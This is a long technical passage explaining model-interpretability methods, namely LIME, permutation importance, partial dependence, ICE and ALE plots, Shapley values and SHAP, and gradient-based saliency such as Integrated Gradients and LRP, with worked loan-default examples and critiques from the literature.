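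*BayLIME* (2020) says that there is no effective way to find the best width, and that analysts usually try several and see whether the explanations make sense. This makes it easy for analysts to keep the explanation they expected. According to *Green LIME* (2025), the width should be small where the model's predictions curve sharply, but analysts seldom know where that is in a complex model. In 2020, Visani, Bagli and Chesani proposed choosing the width by balancing two criteria, but researchers still disagree about how to set it.

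A narrow kernel also makes the explanation depend more on chance. Random copies are mostly far from the original, and the weights in the table show how little a distant copy can count. A run with thousands of copies may therefore depend on the few that happened to land nearby. *GLIME* (2023) traces the instability of LIME's image explanations to this effect. With a small width, the explanation stabilizes only after a very large number of copies.

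Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, because distant copies receive low weights. *S-LIME* (2021) tested this by running LIME 100 times on one prediction from a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each explanation could contain five features, but only three appeared consistently. The lasso is sensitive to small changes in the sample, which adds to the instability. A bank that ran LIME twice on the same refusal might therefore get two different lists of reasons.

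Setting the software's random seed makes every run identical, but the result is still one arbitrary draw. *S-LIME* uses a statistical test to determine how many copies a stable selection needs. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes an alternative that replaces random copies with real training cases similar to the input. This gives the same answer every time but can imitate the model badly where training cases are scarce. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) measures how far repeated runs agree, so the analyst can see when explanations are unstable. *Green LIME* uses methods from the statistical design of experiments to choose the copies more efficiently.

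LIME is more dependable for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that one prediction relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Someone looking for faults needs only one such clue and can confirm it in the data, whereas a refused applicant cannot check the list.

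LIME misses some faults because its simplified description of the input cannot represent them. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph as "retro", greying out patches will not reveal this, because the tone is a property of the whole image. A developer can also hide a model's behaviour by designing the model so that LIME gives misleading explanations.

LIME remains popular. *Green LIME* reports that a search in December 2024 found the method's full name in the title, keywords or abstract of more than 1,000 articles. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still treat it as one of the main attribution methods and cite work that places it and several others in a single function-approximation framework. They recommend that anyone who publishes an attribution state the assumptions behind it, which for LIME include how it draws its altered copies of the input.

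### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman found a way to measure how much a trained model relies on each feature overall without retraining it. An engineer shuffles one column of the data, so that each borrower gets another borrower's value. The column keeps the same values but loses its connection to the outcome, and the rise in the model's error shows how much the model depended on that feature. The alternative, removing each feature and retraining, is slow and produces a different model every time.

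Suppose a model predicts that borrowers with a recent delinquency will default and that all others will repay. Among 1,000 borrowers held back from training, 200 have a recent delinquency, and 150 of those default. Of the other 800, 50 default. The model is wrong about 50 people in each group, so its error rate is 10 per cent.

After shuffling, 200 borrowers still have a delinquency on record, but they are now a random selection. About 20 per cent of them default, the same as among all borrowers, so the model wrongly predicts default for about 160 people. It also wrongly predicts repayment for about 160 of the other 800. The error is now 32 per cent, an increase of 220 per cent.

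A model that ignored delinquencies and predicted that everyone would repay would be wrong only 20 per cent of the time. The shuffled error is higher because the model still relies on the delinquency column, which is no longer informative. Permutation importance therefore measures how much this model relies on a feature, which can greatly exceed the accuracy a new model would lose if trained without that feature.

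Breiman introduced the procedure for forests in *Random Forests* (2001), where it needs no separate test data. Each tree in a forest trains on a random draw of the records, which leaves some out. Breiman shuffled the values of one variable in each tree's left-out records and ran those records down the tree. He then compared the trees' most common prediction for each record with its true class. In records of how 435 members of Congress voted on 16 issues, shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error in predicting members' party. A forest that used only the votes on that issue had an error of 4.3 per cent, about the same as with all 16.

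On a diabetes dataset, the same two checks gave conflicting results. Shuffling ranked variable 2 as the most important by far, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest trained on variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7 per cent, against 23.1 per cent with all the variables. Adding variable 6 to variable 2 reduced the error to 26.4 per cent, but adding variable 8 instead reduced it only to 29.4 per cent. Breiman explained that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. If two variables were identical, a forest would use each about equally often, so shuffling either would raise the error by the same amount, but adding one to a forest that already had the other would not reduce the error.

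Permutation importance has since spread from forests to models of every kind, usually with held-out data in place of the left-out records. Because each shuffle is random, analysts commonly average the results of several. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the documentation for a commercial forest program, Breiman and Adele Cutler stopped counting misclassifications in 2003 because they found the count too volatile when there are many variables. They recommended using the margin instead, which is the probability that the forest gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other. If shuffling lowers the probability of the true class from 90 to 60 per cent, the prediction is still right, so the misclassification count doesn't change, but the margin shrinks.

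*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) lists permutation and Shapley values as the two most common ways to measure a feature's overall importance. It also warns that shuffling a feature that is correlated with others creates unrealistic borrowers. Some researchers therefore shuffle values only among borrowers whose other features are similar. This restriction gives correlated features lower scores, even when the model relies on them heavily.

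### Average effects and individual curves

Permutation importance can show that a model relies on credit use, but not whether heavier use raises or lowers the predicted risk. In the same year as Breiman's paper, Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced the partial dependence plot to display such effects. For each value v of the chosen feature, its height is

PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ)

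where rᵢ is the rest of borrower i's record. To find the height at 30 per cent credit use, an analyst sets credit use to 30 per cent for all n borrowers, leaves everything else as it was, and averages the model's predictions. The plot answers the question of how the average prediction would change if everyone had the same value of this feature.

If the model is additive, a partial dependence plot recovers the feature's own curve, apart from a vertical shift. Otherwise, the average it shows may hide large differences between cases. Friedman called it a useful summary only when the feature's effect does not depend too strongly on the other features, and he suggested comparing it with the curves for a few randomly chosen cases.

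Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, turned this check into a plot of its own. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot has one curve per borrower:

ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

Each ICE curve shows how the prediction for one borrower would change if only this feature changed. The partial dependence curve is the average of all these curves.

To show what the average can hide, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases from the equation

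y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂·[x₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where each feature varies evenly between −1 and 1, and the bracket equals 1 if x₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. When x₃ is negative, y falls by 5 for each unit of x₂. When x₃ is positive, the third term adds 10 to the slope, and y rises by 5 per unit. Leaving out the noise and the small first term, the curves are:

| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
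| Cases with x₃ below zero | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Cases with x₃ above zero | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Goldstein and colleagues fitted boosted trees to the simulated data. The partial dependence plot for x₂ was almost flat, wrongly suggesting that x₂ hardly affected the predictions, but the ICE plot showed two sets of steep lines that crossed in the middle. Shuffling x₂ would have raised the model's error sharply, so permutation importance and partial dependence would have given opposite impressions of the feature. They would have disagreed because opposite effects cancel in partial dependence, while permutation importance reflects the size of the effects regardless of direction.

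Something similar happened with real data on Boston house prices. A random forest predicted the median price in each neighbourhood, and its average curve for the age of the houses was nearly flat, with a slight fall. But greater age tended to go with a higher predicted price in neighbourhoods whose houses had more rooms than the median, and with a lower predicted price in the others.

ICE curves often start at very different heights, which makes their slopes hard to compare. Goldstein and colleagues offer a centred version, which subtracts each curve's value at a common starting point so that all the curves begin at zero. They also offer a version that plots the slopes themselves. If the feature does not interact with any other, the slopes all fall on a single line. *VINE* (2019) points out that interesting curves are hard to see in plots with many cases. A simple remedy, which Goldstein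 and colleagues also used, is to draw only a fraction of the curves. Colouring them by a second feature, such as the number of rooms, can show what separates the groups of curves.

### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence and ICE curves both require predictions for borrowers who may not exist, such as someone with a tiny card balance who uses 90 per cent of a large credit limit. Averaging the predictions for people who actually use about 90 per cent would avoid this, but those people have probably also missed more payments, so the average would include the effect of the missed payments. Friedman rejected this approach for that reason.

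Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, keeps to real borrowers but averages changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The method, accumulated local effects (ALE), divides the feature's range into intervals with edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, usually with the same number of people in each. The height of the curve at v is

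ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − constant

The inner sum covers the nₖ people whose actual value lies in interval k, and the outer sum covers the intervals up to the one containing v. The constant shifts the curve to average zero over the data. The curve shows how the prediction changes as the feature rises, given the kind of people who have each value.

Suppose the intervals for credit use are 20–40, 40–60 and 60–80 per cent. For each person in the first interval, the analyst compares the model's predictions with credit use set to 20 and to 40, keeping the rest of the record unchanged. If the second prediction is 1 point higher on average, and the corresponding differences in the other intervals are 4 and 2 points, the curve before centring passes through 0, 1, 5 and 7 at the four edges and is steepest between 40 and 60 per cent.

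Taking differences removes the influence of the other features when their effects add up. For the model f = x₁ + x₂², the two predictions for a person contain the same x₂², which cancels, leaving only the change in x₁. Apley tested this with 200 simulated cases in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal. A decision tree with 100 leaves fitted the data well, but its partial dependence plots were badly wrong because they averaged in predictions for combinations absent from the data, such as a low x₁ with a high x₂. The ALE curves were close to the true effects. Apley then repeated the test 50 times with neural networks and noisy data. The ALE curves stayed close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

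ALE also takes less computation. It needs two predictions per person however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs one per person at every point on the curve. With 50 points, partial dependence takes 25 times as many predictions. The analyst still has to choose the number of intervals, because wide intervals blur the curve and narrow ones contain few people.

Partial dependence and ALE plots can disagree even when the model predicts perfectly everywhere. Apley considers f = x₁x₂, where both features have mean zero and standard deviation one, and their correlation is ρ. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat at zero because positive and negative values of x₂ cancel. The ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2, which is U-shaped if ρ is positive. With a correlation of 0.8, it is −0.4 at x₁ = 0 and 1.2 at x₁ = 2. The curve has this shape because the slope of the prediction in x₁ equals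 x₂, which tends to be high when x₁ is high and low when x₁ is low. The prediction therefore mostly rises with x₁ at high values of x₁ and mostly falls at low values.

Apley thinks the choice between these two curves has little practical importance, because nobody should interpret a feature's effect in isolation when it interacts strongly with another. Both methods can also plot the joint effect of two features, and in this case both plots would reveal the interaction. ALE curves are averages, so they can hide opposite individual slopes, as partial dependence curves can. In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, where the features were independent, the ALE curve for x₂ would also have been nearly flat.

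All three plots remain in use, and Zhu and Apley describe ALE as widely adopted where features are strongly correlated. For example, *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which describes a rule-based prediction method, uses ALE curves with 20 intervals to show how each numerical feature changes a patient's predicted hazard, a measure of risk over time. Zhu and Apley have also turned ALE into an importance score. To keep opposite effects from cancelling, they accumulate the local changes along many separate paths through the data instead of averaging them first, and then measure how much the resulting curves vary. In their tests, the score required far less computation than permutation. It ranked features similarly when correlations were mild and more reliably when they were strong.

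## Dividing a prediction among features: Shapley values and SHAP

Permutation importance and effect plots describe how a model treats many borrowers. A refused applicant may want to know how much of their own predicted risk came from their income and how much from their debts.

Suppose a third of a bank's borrowers have a low income, and 40 per cent have high debts, whatever their income. The bank's model predicts a 5 per cent risk of default for anyone without a low income, 30 per cent for people with a low income and low debts, and 80 per cent for people with a low income and high debts. The average prediction is 20 per cent, so an applicant with a low income and high debts is 60 percentage points above it. Changing one feature at a time gives effects that do not add up to 60. Giving the applicant the incomes of random borrowers lowers the predicted risk by 50 points on average, and giving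 them random borrowers' debts lowers it by 30, for a total of 80. The total is too large because the two features interact, and each change removes their joint effect.

### Sharing a payout among players

Lloyd Shapley, an American game theorist, solved a general version of this problem in 1953. In his version, several players earn a payout together, and each smaller group of them, called a coalition, could have earned a known amount without the others. To find each player's fair share, Shapley let the players join one at a time, credited each with the resulting increase in the payout, and averaged these credits over every possible order of joining.

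For a prediction, the players are the features, and v(S) is the average prediction when the bank knows only the applicant's features in S. In the loan example, v is 0.2 for no features, 0.5 for income alone, 0.3 for debt alone and 0.8 for both.

| Order of joining | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
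| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Income therefore accounts for 40 of the 60 points and debt for 20. For d features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every coalition S that does not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, this fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one feature, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other features. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i joins S.

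Shapley showed that this is the only division that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. | Σᵢ φᵢ = v(all) − v(none) |
| Symmetry | Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal scores. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ |
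| Dummy | A feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 |
| Linearity | If v is a weighted sum of two value functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. | φᵢ(au + bw) = aφᵢ(u) + bφᵢ(w) |

We can show that only the Shapley value satisfies the axioms by breaking v into pieces that each belong to one coalition and count only when all its members are present. In the loan example, the pieces are 0.3 for income, 0.1 for debt and 0.2 for the pair. The dummy axiom gives features outside a coalition none of its piece. Symmetry and completeness make the members share it equally, and linearity means each feature's shares add up. Income gets 0.3 plus half of 0.2, which is 0.4, and debt gets 0.1 plus half of 0.2, which is 0.2. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) describe the Shapley value this way in *Unifying Feature-Based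 Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, as distributing every interaction equally among the features involved.

Linearity is the least obvious of the four axioms. Without it, the bank could give every non-dummy feature an equal share, here 0.3. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that linearity suits models with strong interactions. Their example model multiplies together independent features that each average zero. Unless every feature is known, the average prediction is zero, so the whole output comes from all the features jointly. Each of the d features therefore gets f(x)/d, even if one has a far larger value than the rest.

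### From game theory to SHAP

Statisticians first used Shapley values to divide the variance that a linear regression explains, which required fitting a separate regression for every subset of features. In papers from 2010 and 2014, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied them to single predictions of any trained model. They avoided retraining by filling in the absent features with values from the training data, and saved time by sampling.

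Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the resulting scores SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME, explain a prediction as a sum of one score per feature. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three properties: completeness, a zero score for any feature missing from the input, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's score does not fall.

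*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) showed that an older method violates consistency. That method credits features only in the order in which the tree tests them. Suppose a tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and all four combinations of the symptoms are equally common. The tree tests fever first, and for a patient with both symptoms the older method credits cough with 40 points. A second model adds 10 points for any cough, and its tree tests cough first. The older method now credits cough with only 25 points, although cough matters more in this model. The Shapley value averages the credit over both orders, so cough's score rises from 30 to 35.

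Lundberg and colleagues also told 34 online participants about a patient whose predicted risk rose from 20 to 80 under the first model, and asked them to divide the 60-point increase between its two features. The most common answer was 30 each, which is the Shapley division. This is some evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of fair credit, at least for a model with two symmetrical features.

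The scores are easy to interpret for a linear model with independent features, where each score is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. If each late payment adds 3 points to the predicted risk, and an applicant has four late payments against an average of one, late payments get a score of 9 points.

### Computing the scores

The formula needs the value of v for all 2^d coalitions. With 20 features there are about a million, and if each average uses 100 borrowers, explaining one applicant takes over 100 million predictions. Some models have shortcuts, but Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) note in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* that the exact calculation for neural networks is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. For such models, analysts estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions.

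Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP does this with a regression much like LIME's. Each coalition is one data point, described by a 1 for every feature present and a 0 for every feature absent, and its outcome is v(S). The method fits a linear model to these points by least squares, with the weights

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the linear model has to match both exactly, which guarantees completeness. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. LIME has no such rule for its kernel.

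In the loan example, the two scores must add up to 0.6. The coalition with only income would give income a score of 0.3, and the coalition with only debt would give debt 0.1. These add up to 0.4, which is 0.2 too low. The two coalitions have equal weight, so least squares splits the shortfall equally, giving 0.4 for income and 0.2 for debt.

KernelSHAP's estimates approach the exact values as the sample of coalitions grows. A popular refinement, paired sampling, also evaluates each sampled coalition's complement, the features it leaves out. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains that this tends to help because the scores depend only on the differences between the predictions for coalitions and for their complements. For instance, income's score is half of (0.8 − 0.2) + (0.5 − 0.3). The paper's estimator, OddSHAP, was the most accurate when it could evaluate many coalitions.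 *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression and also improves on KernelSHAP.

The structure of a decision tree makes it possible to compute exact Shapley values without evaluating each coalition separately. To find v(S) for a tree, an algorithm starts at the top and follows the applicant's answer at each question about a feature in S. At any other question, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training borrowers who took it. Repeating this for each coalition would take 2^d passes. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, makes a single pass and tracks the proportion of coalitions of each size that reach each branch. It tracks sizes because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on them. By linearity, the scores for an ensemble are the sums of the scores for its trees.

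For T trees with L leaves and depth D, the running time grows with TLD² instead of TL2^d. Lundberg and colleagues reported explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) computes the same scores by averaging over a probability. Suppose the bank knows the applicant's debts with probability p. Adding income then raises the prediction by 0.3 + 0.2p on average. Income's Shapley value is the average of this over all p from 0 to 1, which is 0.4. For the trees tested, eight values of p were enough to match the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The original TreeSHAP becomes numerically unstable on trees more than 32 levels deep, but Quadrature-TreeSHAP stayed accurate. The new method has replaced TreeSHAP in the code of XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees.

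Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, Woodelf, speeds up a more demanding version of the calculation, which replaces absent features with values from a separate background dataset. The times below are for ordinary processors, except that the 44 minutes was the best earlier result on any hardware:

| Task | Earlier method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 predictions from 1,000 trees (census data) | TreeSHAP, 7.8 seconds | Quadrature-TreeSHAP, 1.3 seconds |
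| 1,000 predictions from 10,000 trees (images of clothing) | TreeSHAP, 52 seconds | Quadrature-TreeSHAP, 5.6 seconds |
| 3 million predictions with 5 million background rows | 44 minutes | Woodelf, 2.7 minutes |

Computing time is therefore rarely an obstacle for a bank that uses boosted trees. Methods that work on any model remain much slower. In tests by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, 2026), the SHAP software took an average of 281 seconds to compute scores for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits.

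### What the axioms leave open

Lundberg and Lee called their uniqueness theorem a strong incentive to use SHAP values, but the theorem only fixes how to divide the prediction once someone has chosen v. Most models need a value for every feature, so they cannot make a prediction without the applicant's income. The analyst has to decide what counts as the prediction when income is unknown, and Sarpong and Commey describe this as often the most consequential choice in the procedure.

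Suppose the bank fills in absent features from one reference borrower instead of averaging over all borrowers. If that person has a low income and low debts, the applicant's debts get all 50 points of the difference and income gets none. If the reference borrower has a higher income and low debts, income gets 50 points and debts get 25. Both divisions satisfy all four axioms.

The SHAP software uses more than one v. Lundberg and Lee defined v as an average over people who share the applicant's known features. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP instead samples the absent features independently of the known ones, which gives different scores if features are correlated. The usual form of TreeSHAP takes its averages from the branches of the tree, so Wettenstein and colleagues warn that it can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions.

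The axioms also do not guarantee that the scores show how to change a prediction. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 gets the maximum prediction, 2, so the feature scores +2. Any change to x would lower that person's prediction, although the positive score might suggest raising x. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues have since proved that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about how a model responds to changes.

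### Irrelevant features with high scores

Kumar and colleagues noted that some versions of SHAP can credit a feature the model never uses if it is correlated with one the model does use. Starting in 2023, Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva published a more basic objection, showing that exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one even when the features are independent.

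Their definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that has no unnecessary members. Létoffé and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model of two features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
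|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Take the case where both features are 1 and the output is 1. Feature 1 guarantees this output, so feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with feature 1, 1.25 with feature 2, and 1 with both. The scores are

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½ (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

The Shapley values give all the credit to feature 2, which is irrelevant here, and none to feature 1, which settled the output. Feature 1 scores zero because learning its value raises the average by 0.25 in one order and lowers it by 0.25 in the other. Feature 2 scores 0.25 because its value would matter if feature 1 were 0, though here it is not. This does not violate the dummy axiom, which applies only to features that never change v.

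*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest Shapley value is irrelevant to the prediction, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the argument to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports initial experiments in which Shapley values were also misleading for publicly available classifiers, which suggests that the problem is not limited to toy models. Létoffé and colleagues add an example of a model whose output varies continuously, so the problem does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

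Other defences of SHAP are practical. Létoffé and colleagues quote users who credit it with significant discoveries and who note that Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Christoph Molnar, in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, says that in his experience SHAP, permutation importance and partial dependence usually gave a coherent picture of a model, but he calls this evidence anecdotal. These replies support using SHAP as one check among several, but they do not refute the calculations in the counterexamples.

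Another objection is that the counterexamples depend on one definition of v, and the critics' own remedy largely builds on this point. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of v and keeps Shapley's formula. Its new value function is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. This resembles the function Shapley and Martin Shubik used in 1954 to measure voting power, where a voter gets credit only for turning a losing coalition into a winning one. In the two-feature example, feature 1 now scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proposes related scores that are zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant.

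In the loan example, the new function explains the refusal instead of the predicted risk. If the bank refuses anyone above 15 per cent, a low income is enough for refusal, because the risk is then at least 30 per cent whatever the debts. Income therefore scores 1 and debt 0. The ordinary scores of 40 and 20 points could mislead this applicant, since paying off the debts would not have changed the decision. If the limit were 50 per cent, refusal would require both features, and each would score ½. The new scores explain the decision better to the applicant, but they do not show how far each feature moved the risk.

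These scores are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of similar scores for database queries, points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier. Unless NP-hard problems have efficient solutions, then, no score that always respects relevance can be computed efficiently in general. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, tests sufficiency only against a sample of cases, so it can mistakenly label a set of features sufficient if the sample lacks a counterexample.

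Létoffé and colleagues compared the five top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings that share no features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, but below 0.25 on about half of the datasets and 0.00 on the handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated, which overstates the result for the smaller datasets. Still, the choice of v can change which features rank highest on ordinary data. These differences count as errors in SHAP only for someone who wants to know which features settled the prediction, as a refused applicant might. An engineer who wants to know why a predicted risk is 80 per cent instead of 20 needs scores in percentage points.

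## Gradients and heatmaps for neural networks

Shapley values take much longer to compute for neural networks than for trees, especially when the input is an image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input numbers, so even removing them one at a time would take about 150,000 predictions. But developers train neural networks by computing gradients, and nearly the same calculation can score every pixel at once.

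### What a gradient measures

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

The gradient of the network's output with respect to its input is a list of slopes, one per input number. Each slope is how fast the output would change if that number changed slightly and all the others stayed the same. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "dog" by 0.03, the slope at that pixel is about 3. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in a single backward pass, using the chain rule to multiply the slopes of successive layers.

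Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these slopes into a heatmap. They started from a linear model, whose weights show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates its score for class c:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute slope among the three colour channels and displayed it as brightness. The bright pixels in this saliency map are those where a small change affects the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, but they had trained their network only on image labels, without the objects' locations.

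A slope measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which can differ greatly from how much that input contributes to the output. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) describe a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The second investment has the larger slope, 10 compared with 1.05, but if the person puts 100,000 euros into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 euros and the second only 10,000.

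Multiplying each slope by the value of its input gives these contributions:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S_c/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies the slopes by the image and keeps the sign of each slope, so it can separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Researchers proposed it in 2016 to make heatmaps sharper. Ancona and colleagues note that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself.

Gradient maps also tend to be speckled, because the slopes of a deep network can vary a great deal between nearly identical images. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes a simple remedy, which is to add random noise to the image n times and average the resulting maps:

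R̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ R(x + noiseₖ)

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that the method's inventors got the sharpest maps when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging the signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. The smoother map therefore explains a slightly different function, and may not be more faithful to the original model even if it looks cleaner.

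### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

All of these methods can miss a feature that clearly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both the gradient and gradient times input give x a score of 0, although x is the only input and has raised the output from 0 to 1. SmoothGrad hardly helps, because with noise of standard deviation 0.4, fewer than 1 per cent of the noisy copies fall below 1, and the average slope is therefore less than 0.01. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that whole networks flatten out in this way on many inputs, a problem known as saturation.

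They therefore proposed a requirement called sensitivity. If an input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the two predictions differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, satisfies it by averaging the slope along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in the output. The method also satisfies completeness, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in the output between its ends.

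In practice, a computer approximates the integral from the slopes at 20 to 300 points on the line, which usually gets within 5 per cent of the exact value. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up and using more points if they do not. They use a black image as the baseline for photographs and a vector of zeros for text. A different baseline can change the scores.

The method helped researchers find faults in two models. One, which sorted questions by the type of answer required, had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. The other, a chemistry model, gave identical scores to atoms with different neighbours, which revealed a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and their bonds.

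Integrated Gradients and Shapley values satisfy similar axioms but can divide credit for the same prediction differently. Suppose a workshop has one bicycle frame and three pairs of wheels. It can make min(x₁, x₂) = 1 bicycle, where x₁ is the number of frames and x₂ is the number of pairs of wheels. With a baseline of no parts, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the frame, because frames are the scarcer part at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the actual parts. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between frames and wheels, because neither is useful without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function as an example and call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective".

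### Passing scores back through the layers

Two other methods also divide up the prediction but need only one backward pass. The older is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. A saliency map shows where a small change would matter, whereas LRP aims to show how much each pixel contributed to the decision. It starts with the prediction itself, called the relevance of the output unit, and passes it back one layer at a time. In the version known as the ε-rule, unit i receives

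rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) ] · rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the weighted signal from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and zⱼ is the total that unit j receives, including its bias. The small number ε prevents division by zero. If a unit with a relevance of 8 received signals of 3 and 1, it passes back 6 and 2. Apart from what goes to the biases and to ε, the total relevance is the same in every layer.

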